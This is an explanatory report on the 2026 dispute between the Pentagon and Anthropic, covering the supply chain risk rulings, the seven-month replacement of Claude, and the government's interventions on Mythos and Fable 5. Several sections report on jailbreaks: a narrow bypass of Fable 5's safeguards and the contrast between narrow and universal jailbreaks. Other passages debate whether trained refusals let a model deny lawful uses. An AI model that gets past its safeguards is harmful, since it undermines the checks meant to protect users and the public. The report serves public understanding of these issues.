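The Pentagon's main worry was that forces relying on a tool might discover during an operation that the supplier forbade a lawful use they needed. In his memorandum, Michael called this "an operational veto" and wrote that Anthropic had also asked for a role in approving operational decisions. He later said he was referring to a meeting on 4 December, at which Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the limits.

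Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, put the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming essential to a mission and then keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders can't be sure what they have. In *In Claude We Trust?* (2026), he had argued that the terms of war are a matter for the federal government, including Congress, not a rich company with an ideological agenda.

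Anthropic answered that it had set its terms openly and had never tried to direct an operation. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had not objected to particular operations. At the appeals court hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the usage policy.

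The offer of exceptions probably hurt Anthropic, though the company may have meant it as flexibility. A commander waiting for a company to answer the phone is in a worse position than one who knew months earlier that the answer was no. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier. To justify a designation as well, the government argued that ordinary purchasing decisions would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, since much of its technology reached the military inside other companies' products. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum did not mention this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to exclude risky subcontractors.

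Michael also cited as evidence a question from an unnamed Anthropic executive, who had asked a Pentagon software contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. The contractor was apparently Palantir, and the operation was apparently the Maduro raid. Bot Mutiny quotes Michael as writing that the question "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working".

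Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it. His own memorandum described the use as "clearly permitted" by the terms of service, so the usage limits did not prevent it.

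According to AEI, a conservative think tank, President Trump and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had described the raid in enough detail that anyone at Anthropic had good reason to ask whether its technology had been used. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, so it has to ask someone who can. Still, an officer who heard about the call might well have wondered what the company would do if it disliked the answer.

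The Pentagon's third argument was that the buyer of an opaque model depends partly on the maker's honesty. Michael wrote that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and cited Anthropic's behaviour in the press as a sign of hostility. Anthropic replied with its evidence about access and testing. In California, after the government conceded points about the technology, distrust of Anthropic was the only part of the argument specific to the company.

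The evidence for this distrust was thin. Openly refusing a contract term is a poor sign of planned sabotage, since a saboteur would have had good reason to sign. The government also cited a leaked staff memo in which Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and wrote that the administration disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump. The memo may have annoyed officials, but the press published it on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designations.

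### Two laws with different definitions

In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff (2026) called the designation unprecedented. Hegseth based it on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a global electronics industry had left military networks open to attack. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which applies to agencies across the government.

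| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Intended effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
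| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology and the data on it |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires notice to Congress and omits the usual advance procedure for suppliers | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless national security is urgent |
| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

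Lin held that the older statute covers covert acts and hacks, not a company's public position on contract terms. She noted that the Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". When she first blocked the measures in March, she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential adversary for disagreeing with it, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

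In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. The statute doesn't mention adversaries, and they concluded that it doesn't require a bad motive either. Katsas wrote that the definition of supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, a company that shapes a product to decline certain tasks poses a supply chain risk, however good its intentions.

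He also wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. A judge could therefore accept both readings without contradiction. The courts did disagree on other questions, including whether the Pentagon had properly considered milder measures, as both statutes require. Lin found only stock phrases in the record saying that it had, and no discussion of alternatives in the six identical notices Hegseth sent to congressional committees. Katsas accepted "a clean break" because the alternative was to examine every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor.

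Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about notice. Lin saw no emergency that excused the Pentagon from hearing Anthropic first, since the department controlled when any future model went into service. The D.C. Circuit held that the need for speed justified a hearing afterwards, and that any error under the statute was harmless. The Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had denied reconsideration on 3 June. A critic might answer that the later hearing had little chance of changing Hegseth's mind, since he had publicly called his decision "final" in February.

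### How the courts read the technical facts

Lin relied on Anthropic's lack of access to the model after delivery, while Katsas relied on its training of the model before delivery. The D.C. Circuit described how Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and to follow a "constitution", a set of principles including respect for privacy and political freedom. The court treated these as restrictions encoded in the product, and therefore as a possible way to "deny" the product's function.

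Lin called the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit", which would make it separate from the restrictions trained into Claude. If that is right, signing the Pentagon's clause would have removed the two limits from the contract without changing the model's behaviour. Removing the trained restrictions would have required a different model. The majority's examples of refusals don't show that Claude had blocked either of the two disputed uses.

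The majority still had reason to worry. A developer's values influence what its model learns, and a model trained to respect privacy might refuse a surveillance task even if nobody wrote a rule about that task. Anthropic could not rule out such a refusal, and neither could any other developer that trains its models to refuse harmful requests, as nearly all do. The definition the D.C. Circuit adopted therefore seems to fit most commercial AI models, and its effect would depend on which companies the Pentagon chose to designate.

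### Contract terms or criticism

The rulings conflict most sharply over free speech. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its opinions, even if it could have ended the contract for another reason. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, but the D.C. Circuit found that it had not.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's argument, which is based on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it one of the July 2025 agreements, kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay, and acted only when the talks failed. Katsas disliked the language of Hegseth's post, which accused Anthropic of "virtue-signaling", but thought the post was in substance about the contract.

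Lin used a longer timeline to reach the opposite conclusion. The limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance. Nobody in the government called the company a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the disagreement. Michael's memorandum then listed the company's public statements among the reasons its "risk level" had risen. Lin also cited a government filing that described a danger of secret tampering "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing on 27 February.

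Timing alone can't settle the matter, because Anthropic refused the term and criticized it in the same public statement. Hegseth made the designation conditional on whether Anthropic signed, which favours Katsas's view. But the ban on all commercial activity favours Lin's, because it went far beyond removing Claude from military systems, and a wish to make an example of the company explains that better than a fear of faulty software. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the formal exclusion under the 2018 law, which makes the court's contractual explanation easier to accept.

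The September ruling has more practical effect on the Pentagon than Lin's judgment does, because one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's judgment helps Anthropic mainly with civilian agencies and with Pentagon contractors' other business. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy anything, and wrote that it was free to choose its AI vendor.

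### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 law. She read "manipulate" as an act of the same kind as the others in the law's list, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In passages quoted by CCIA, she concluded from the wording and the legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic, by contrast, had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow.

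Henderson also said that under the majority's reading, a future supplier would immediately count as a risk if it were willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The company would have to accept the secretary's demands or be designated a national security threat. She did not reach the First Amendment question because she found that the statute did not authorize the exclusion.

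A case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that Henderson thought Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. This is the reverse of her position, and the writer may have left out a "not". She had already made her view clear at the hearing in May, where she said that "for the life of me" she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Law & Crime.

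On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the three judges or by the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the advance notice Congress required. It also cites the conflict with Lin's ruling. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) supports Anthropic's reading of the statute, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own statements pointed to other threats.

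The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favourable to the executive. Those cases show the full court is willing to step in, but the prediction also depends on how often it has declined to.

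In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. The two sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal against the August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit. If the two appeals courts disagreed about the First Amendment, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to hear the case.

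### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to prioritize orders needed for national defense. Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide its services without the two limits. Within three days he had chosen the opposite label, and Lin treated the change as evidence that Hegseth did not really fear sabotage.

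The two labels do not always contradict each other. The Pentagon may depend on a part made only by one unreliable factory, and that dependence makes the unreliability dangerous. Officials could have seen Claude the same way, as a model they needed from a company they could not command. Hegseth's order that Anthropic keep providing services for up to six months fits this view, as does Trump's threat to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company did not help during the phase-out.

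But the threat makes sense as a response to only one of the risks that the government described. An order overriding the contract's usage limits would have resolved a dispute over those limits, because the model was already on military systems. But forcing an angry supplier to keep delivering new versions would have increased the risk that Anthropic would hide something harmful in one of them. The threat therefore supports Katsas's view that the dispute was about a contract and undermines the claims about sabotage in Michael's memorandum.

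Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has decided whether the government could use the act to force a developer to give up its usage policy. An order to train a new model without certain refusals would be more legally doubtful and harder to enforce. The government can seize or copy an existing model's weights, but it needs the developer's staff to train a new model, and it would have to judge whether they had done their best.

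The threat also suggests that the Pentagon could not have replaced Claude within days, because if it could have, it would have had little reason to compel Anthropic to supply the model. Even after the designations, parts of the government sought access to Mythos, Anthropic's newer model.

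## The replacement of Claude and the May 2026 agreements

The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude from its systems. Hegseth announced the break on 27 February 2026, and by 5 October the department had stopped using the model. Meanwhile, it made agreements with eight other companies to put AI on its classified networks. The removal is the best test so far of how hard it is to replace a frontier model that a military already depends on, but much of the public evidence comes from the officials who oversaw the removal.

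### Seven months of removal

Eight days before the break, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available only on unclassified ones. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that xAI won approval for classified settings in the last week of February, but Grok still had to be installed there and connected to the software that analysts use.

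Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The chief information officer gave military organizations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Three days after Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon began asking 25 "power users" which rival model they liked best, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026).

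Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran. The article connects Claude with the war more directly than the military's own reference to "advanced AI tools".

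The war was then at its height. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites a later statement by Stanley that US forces used Maven for strike missions involving 13,000 targets over 38 days. If those days ran from the start of the war on 28 February, they ended in early April, before the transition could have begun by Stanley's estimate. Claude was therefore probably in use throughout that campaign, even though Hegseth had just declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon seems to have preferred accepting that risk to changing models during the war.

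Defense contractors moved faster than the military. Within about a week of the ban, ten start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it, the firm's managing partner said in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. A start-up can sign up for another commercial model the same day, but analysts on the military's classified networks had no other model available.

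Many military users didn't want to switch. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reported in May that they had been slow to phase out Anthropic's tools, which were widely considered across the federal government to be better than competing ones. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memorandum justifying the designation, had said he was "pretty confident" of finishing the switch within six months without major disruption.

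On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. According to Vincent, he said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He described the move as "on track", but the six months had already run out, so he must have meant a newer schedule. He didn't explain what the 90% measured. The remaining tenth might be one large headquarters if he was counting users, or dozens of small programs, each with its own contractor and approvals, if he was counting systems.

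정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relayed a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. The Pentagon had aimed to stop by the end of August but was reportedly delayed by the number of systems that contained Claude. The article puts the delay at about two months, but the dates it gives are only five weeks apart, a modest overrun for a change across so large an organization. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) also puts the delay at a little over a month, and its headline criticizes the lack of an explanation.

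### What switching involves

The way the Pentagon used Claude made it easier to remove. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent. It sat "on top" of existing software, appeared only in certain places and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon, so maps, databases and message systems could keep working without it.

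Engineers first have to install the new model on the network and connect it to that software. Developers use different formats for prompts, answers and the commands a model issues to search a database. An integrator that already offers several developers' models to commercial customers will have written most of these connections before, so this step may be the quickest.

The prompts take longer because people wrote and adjusted them to suit the old model. Suppose a headquarters has Claude list every unit mentioned in the day's reports, with its place and time, and a second program puts the list on a map. A new model might write "unknown" where Claude left a blank. That would stop the program, and an engineer could fix it that afternoon. The new model might also merge two units with similar names, and the map would be wrong but look fine. Staff can find this kind of error only by running old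 tasks through the new model and checking the results.

Such checks need many examples. If Claude left an important report out of 4% of its summaries and its replacement left one out of 6%, the replacement would make 50% more of these errors. Testers would have to check about 1,900 summaries from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Twenty-five power users are unlikely to notice it, although they will soon notice if a model is slow or clumsy.

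The new service also needs its own security assessment, and an official must sign off on each use. This stage is hard to schedule. ChatGPT arrived almost two months late even on GenAI.mil, which handles only unclassified work.

Finally, users have to learn where the new model fails. An analyst who has worked with Claude for a year may know that it mishandles a certain kind of table and check those answers by habit. That habit doesn't help with a model that reads tables well but confuses dates. Kahn told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon's next step should be training against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Changing models makes this training more urgent because at first nobody has much experience with the new model's mistakes.

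### Whether the replacements are as good

Michael said the change had "been great". He said people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them".

He may be right, but he had argued for removing Claude and would have found it awkward to report that the troops missed it. The remarks that Vincent reported included no test scores, error rates or costs. The comparison was probably also uneven. The version of Claude on Maven may well have dated from before the February break, while the ChatGPT versions were new, and in 2026 a model several months newer would usually seem better regardless of who made it. Speed is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can answer faster by doing less computation.

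The May reports of users reluctant to give up Claude don't contradict Michael. They date from before most users could have tried the replacements on classified work, and people tend to defend a tool they know. A fair comparison would give each model the same tasks and hide from the scorer which model wrote each answer. The Pentagon could do this, since its 2025 contracts with the developers provided for benchmark datasets, but Michael cited no results from such a comparison. So while the case is good evidence that the Pentagon could remove Claude, it is weak evidence of how the change affected quality.

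### The eight companies

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from seven companies on networks at IL6, the level for secret data, and at what it calls IL7. It added an eighth, Oracle, a few hours later. Michael described three kinds of supplier: companies with proprietary models whose weights they do not release, companies with "open source" models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and AWS.

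A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract while others were finalizing the details. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the department had already deployed OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools, but did not say on which networks. SpaceX supplies Grok because it has owned xAI since February.

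| Company | Main product | Status around 1 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT models | Signed for classified networks on 27 February; tools already deployed |
| SpaceX | Grok models | xAI approved for classified use in late February; tools already deployed |
| Google | Gemini models and a cloud | Classified agreement reported on 28 April |
| Reflection | Models with downloadable weights | Not stated |
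| NVIDIA | Chips, and some models with downloadable weights | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Cloud | Already ran a cloud for secret data |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud | Already ran a cloud for secret data, and had supported Claude there |
| Oracle | Cloud | Joined after the first announcement |

Only the first three had a well-known frontier model that could replace Claude. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle mainly supply computing infrastructure, and they can host other companies' models. NVIDIA could contribute chips, models or both. Reflection is a start-up backed by NVIDIA. The announcement, as reported by Breaking Defense and DefenseScoop, didn't specify which Reflection models the Pentagon would use or for what.

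Slightly more has been reported about Google's agreement. A Fudan University article summarizes a Reuters report that cited The Information, a technology news site. The agreement reportedly lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". It says the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control. But it gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions, so an operation can go ahead even if Google thinks it crosses one of those lines and the Pentagon's lawyers disagree.

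A Google spokesperson described the arrangement as access to the company's commercial models through an API, which lets other programs use them. Google could run Gemini for this on its own isolated cloud systems, but public accounts don't show whether it did.

### "Lawful operational use"

The Pentagon said the eight companies would deploy their AI for "lawful operational use". Taken literally, the phrase covers anything the armed forces may legally do in an operation, including planning a strike, breaking into an enemy's network, or drafting supply orders for either. It excludes illegal acts, such as deliberately attacking civilians.

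The phrase does not address legal uses that a developer objects to. Anthropic's two limits at least partly concerned such uses. A company may still negotiate additional wording, as OpenAI and Google did. A press release uses the phrase to describe all eight agreements, but the individual contracts may be stricter or looser.

The Pentagon can also change what counts as lawful during a contract by rewriting its own directive on autonomous weapons. According to the Fudan article, Michael told a Senate hearing in May that the policy on such weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran. If a new directive permits more uses, a supplier whose contract requires only that use be lawful has already agreed to them, probably without another negotiation.

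Kahn thought the Pentagon was wise to put the phrase up front, because doing so acknowledged public anxiety about military AI. The phrase does show the public that the department accepts legal limits. But the Pentagon had accepted those limits throughout its dispute with Anthropic, so the phrase mainly establishes that the government decides doubtful cases.

### Models with downloadable weights

Michael called open-source models "a new effort here at the department". Developers usually call these models open-weight, because they publish the weights but often withhold the training data. Anyone can download the files, run them on suitable hardware and train them further, within the terms of the licence.

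Having a model's weights removes several of the problems the Pentagon had with Claude. The Pentagon can copy the weights to any number of classified networks and keep running them if the developer goes bankrupt or has a dispute with the government. If the model refuses too many legitimate requests, military engineers can retrain it themselves, without persuading a company to do so or waiting for its next version. They can also keep the same version for years if a headquarters values predictable behaviour more than the latest abilities.

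However, the department would have to do more of the work itself. It would need chips, and either staff who can install, test and retrain a large model or a contractor to do this, on whom it would then depend. It would also have no right to the next version. A developer may stop publishing weights once its models become valuable enough to sell, which would leave the Pentagon with an increasingly outdated model.

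An open-weight model is therefore most useful as a reserve. Even if it is worse than the best proprietary model at difficult analysis, it may be good enough to summarize reports for a few months while the Pentagon negotiates with another supplier. If such a model had already been approved and connected in February, the Pentagon could have switched to it on the first day.

### Dependence on several suppliers

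Michael said in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the developer might have fallen behind its rivals and left troops with an inferior tool. He said the industry lead changes every month, "maybe every week". Kahn saw another benefit in using several models, because people who can ask them the same question learn that the answers differ and start to treat each answer with more care.

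Having several suppliers also strengthens the Pentagon in negotiations. The Fudan article argues that a single company is less able to enforce its own usage policy when the department can take the work elsewhere. The designation adds to this pressure, because a developer that refuses a use may now be excluded as well as replaced. Seventeen former national security officials have warned the D.C. Circuit that its ruling against Anthropic "will threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026).

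An agreement with a second supplier doesn't provide a working substitute. Each additional model needs its own tests, approvals and prompts, and these must be repeated for every new version. An agency that has done this work for three models can probably switch between them in days, but one that has approved three and built all its procedures around one of them will be in much the same position as in February 2026.

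The eight companies also offer fewer independent alternatives than their number suggests. OpenAI sells its models to the Pentagon through Amazon's cloud, which had also supported Claude, and most developers run their models on NVIDIA's chips. If a cloud region for secret data failed, every model hosted in it would stop at once. According to Michael, OpenAI's and xAI's models took over work that Claude had done in Maven, while Palantir's software remained. Changing the model took seven months, with three American rivals ready to supply another and the software around it left in place. Replacing Palantir or the cloud provider would also require moving the data, user permissions and approvals, and would very likely take longer.

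## Government controls on the most advanced models in 2026

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, one of its agencies was reportedly using a newer, more capable Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model's skill at hacking worried officials enough that the government began to intervene in how companies release commercial AI. By December, officials were also worried about code-breaking. The interventions covered models that companies were selling, or planned to sell, to the public, whether or not they were on classified networks.

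### Claude Mythos Preview and the NSA

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to only about 40 organizations because the company considered the model's offensive cyber abilities too dangerous for a wider release. Those organizations mostly used it to look for exploitable flaws in their own systems, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

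To find such a flaw, a model reads a program's source code, identifies a likely mistake, writes an input that should trigger it, and runs the program to check. For example, a program may set aside 256 bytes of memory for a name and never check the name's length. A longer name overwrites the memory next to it, which may let an attacker run their own commands. Human experts do the same work much more slowly. The result can help the program's owner fix the flaw or help anyone else break in.

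Two people told Axios that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview, and one said other parts of the department were too. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). How the NSA used the model is unclear. The agency protects American secret networks and also breaks into foreign ones, so it had uses for the model in both defense and attack. It could have scanned commercial software over an ordinary connection, but it would have needed a copy of the model on an isolated network to examine secret code.

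Meanwhile, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's technology endangered national security. The six-month phase-out allowed continued use of older products, but Mythos Preview was new, and adopting it is hard to reconcile with phasing out Anthropic.

By mid-April the White House was discussing with Anthropic how the rest of the government might use its Mythos model. Even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). On 17 April Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Sources expected the next steps to involve departments other than the Pentagon.

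### The June order on early access

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology executives and his former AI adviser David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

Order 14409 told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Officials then set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The law firm Pillsbury notes that the NSA's director makes that decision in consultation with other officials.

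A developer may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. A public launch could come later than this limited release. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't check whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company.

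These controls were formally voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) cautions that the framework could still become a foundation for more substantial oversight. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

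### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. It directed Anthropic, under US export controls, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute.

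The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no quick way to block only foreigners, presumably because it couldn't check the citizenship of hundreds of millions of users overnight, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the ban the first known use of export controls of this kind.

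Commerce could act this quickly because Anthropic controls its commercial service. The same letter to Anthropic would not have stopped a copy of the model running on an isolated network.

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), Amazon had reportedly sent the administration a report on a technique that gave access to Mythos 5, and the White House worried that China could use it. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, so it had little reason to invent a problem with Anthropic's product.

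Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as a bypass of Fable 5, the public version. The two accounts are compatible, because someone who gets past Fable's safeguards may gain access to some of Mythos's capabilities. But Anthropic considered the technique trivial. It essentially involved asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and the company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

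Anthropic also distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which get a model to help with a particular kind of request, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of its abilities. The company said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. It suspected that no developer could yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

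This is a strong objection to the evidence as Anthropic describes it, but a weak result from one demonstration doesn't settle the matter. Officials may have worried less about those vulnerabilities than about what a more skilled attacker could get from the same model. The letter didn't detail the concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent process and technical standards.

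Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, after 19 days, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

### GPT-5.6 and the question of licensing

On 26 June, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Before this release, it was reasonable to suspect that the administration was punishing Anthropic again. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the episode that the policy did not apply only to Anthropic.

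OpenAI said it had told the government about its partners' participation, but RANE described the partners as vetted by the government. OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July, 12 days after the limited release, that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system in all but name, as do Lawfare and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. The government had no formal power to make OpenAI wait, but it had just forced OpenAI's main competitor to withdraw two models, so OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional.

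In practice, the 2026 system resembles licensing but lacks most of the features that make licensing predictable. A company applying for an ordinary licence can read the standard, learn why it failed and appeal, whereas officials under the 2026 system can keep the standard secret and make requests that leave a court little to review. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use such power to let one political party's campaign have a new model before its opponent, or to hold back a company while clearing its competitor, but it gives no evidence that this has happened.

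Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order less as a new response to risk than as a continuation of the administration's habit of governing through broad executive discretion. That habit may well explain the secrecy and the lack of fixed rules, but it less readily explains why officials acted on these particular models, each of which was among its developer's most capable.

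### Weaknesses in internet cryptography

The last intervention of the year concerned research on models that no customer had yet used. Much of the internet's security relies on mathematical operations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product. The widely used RSA system depends on this difficulty. A much faster way to recover the primes would weaken RSA everywhere at once, and programmers could not fix it with a patch.

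On 2 December the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and should also withstand quantum computers. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later.

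Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken the older methods. The agency also suggested RSA with longer, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap where operators can't upgrade yet. It would be unlikely to recommend that if it thought RSA was about to fail completely.

The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

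The two companies responded on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the government's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the papers on lattice cryptography Anthropic had published days earlier.

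The companies did not mention the reported request or announce a pause. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. These steps would partly serve the purpose of the reported request by keeping dangerous knowledge within a small group, while letting the companies continue their research.

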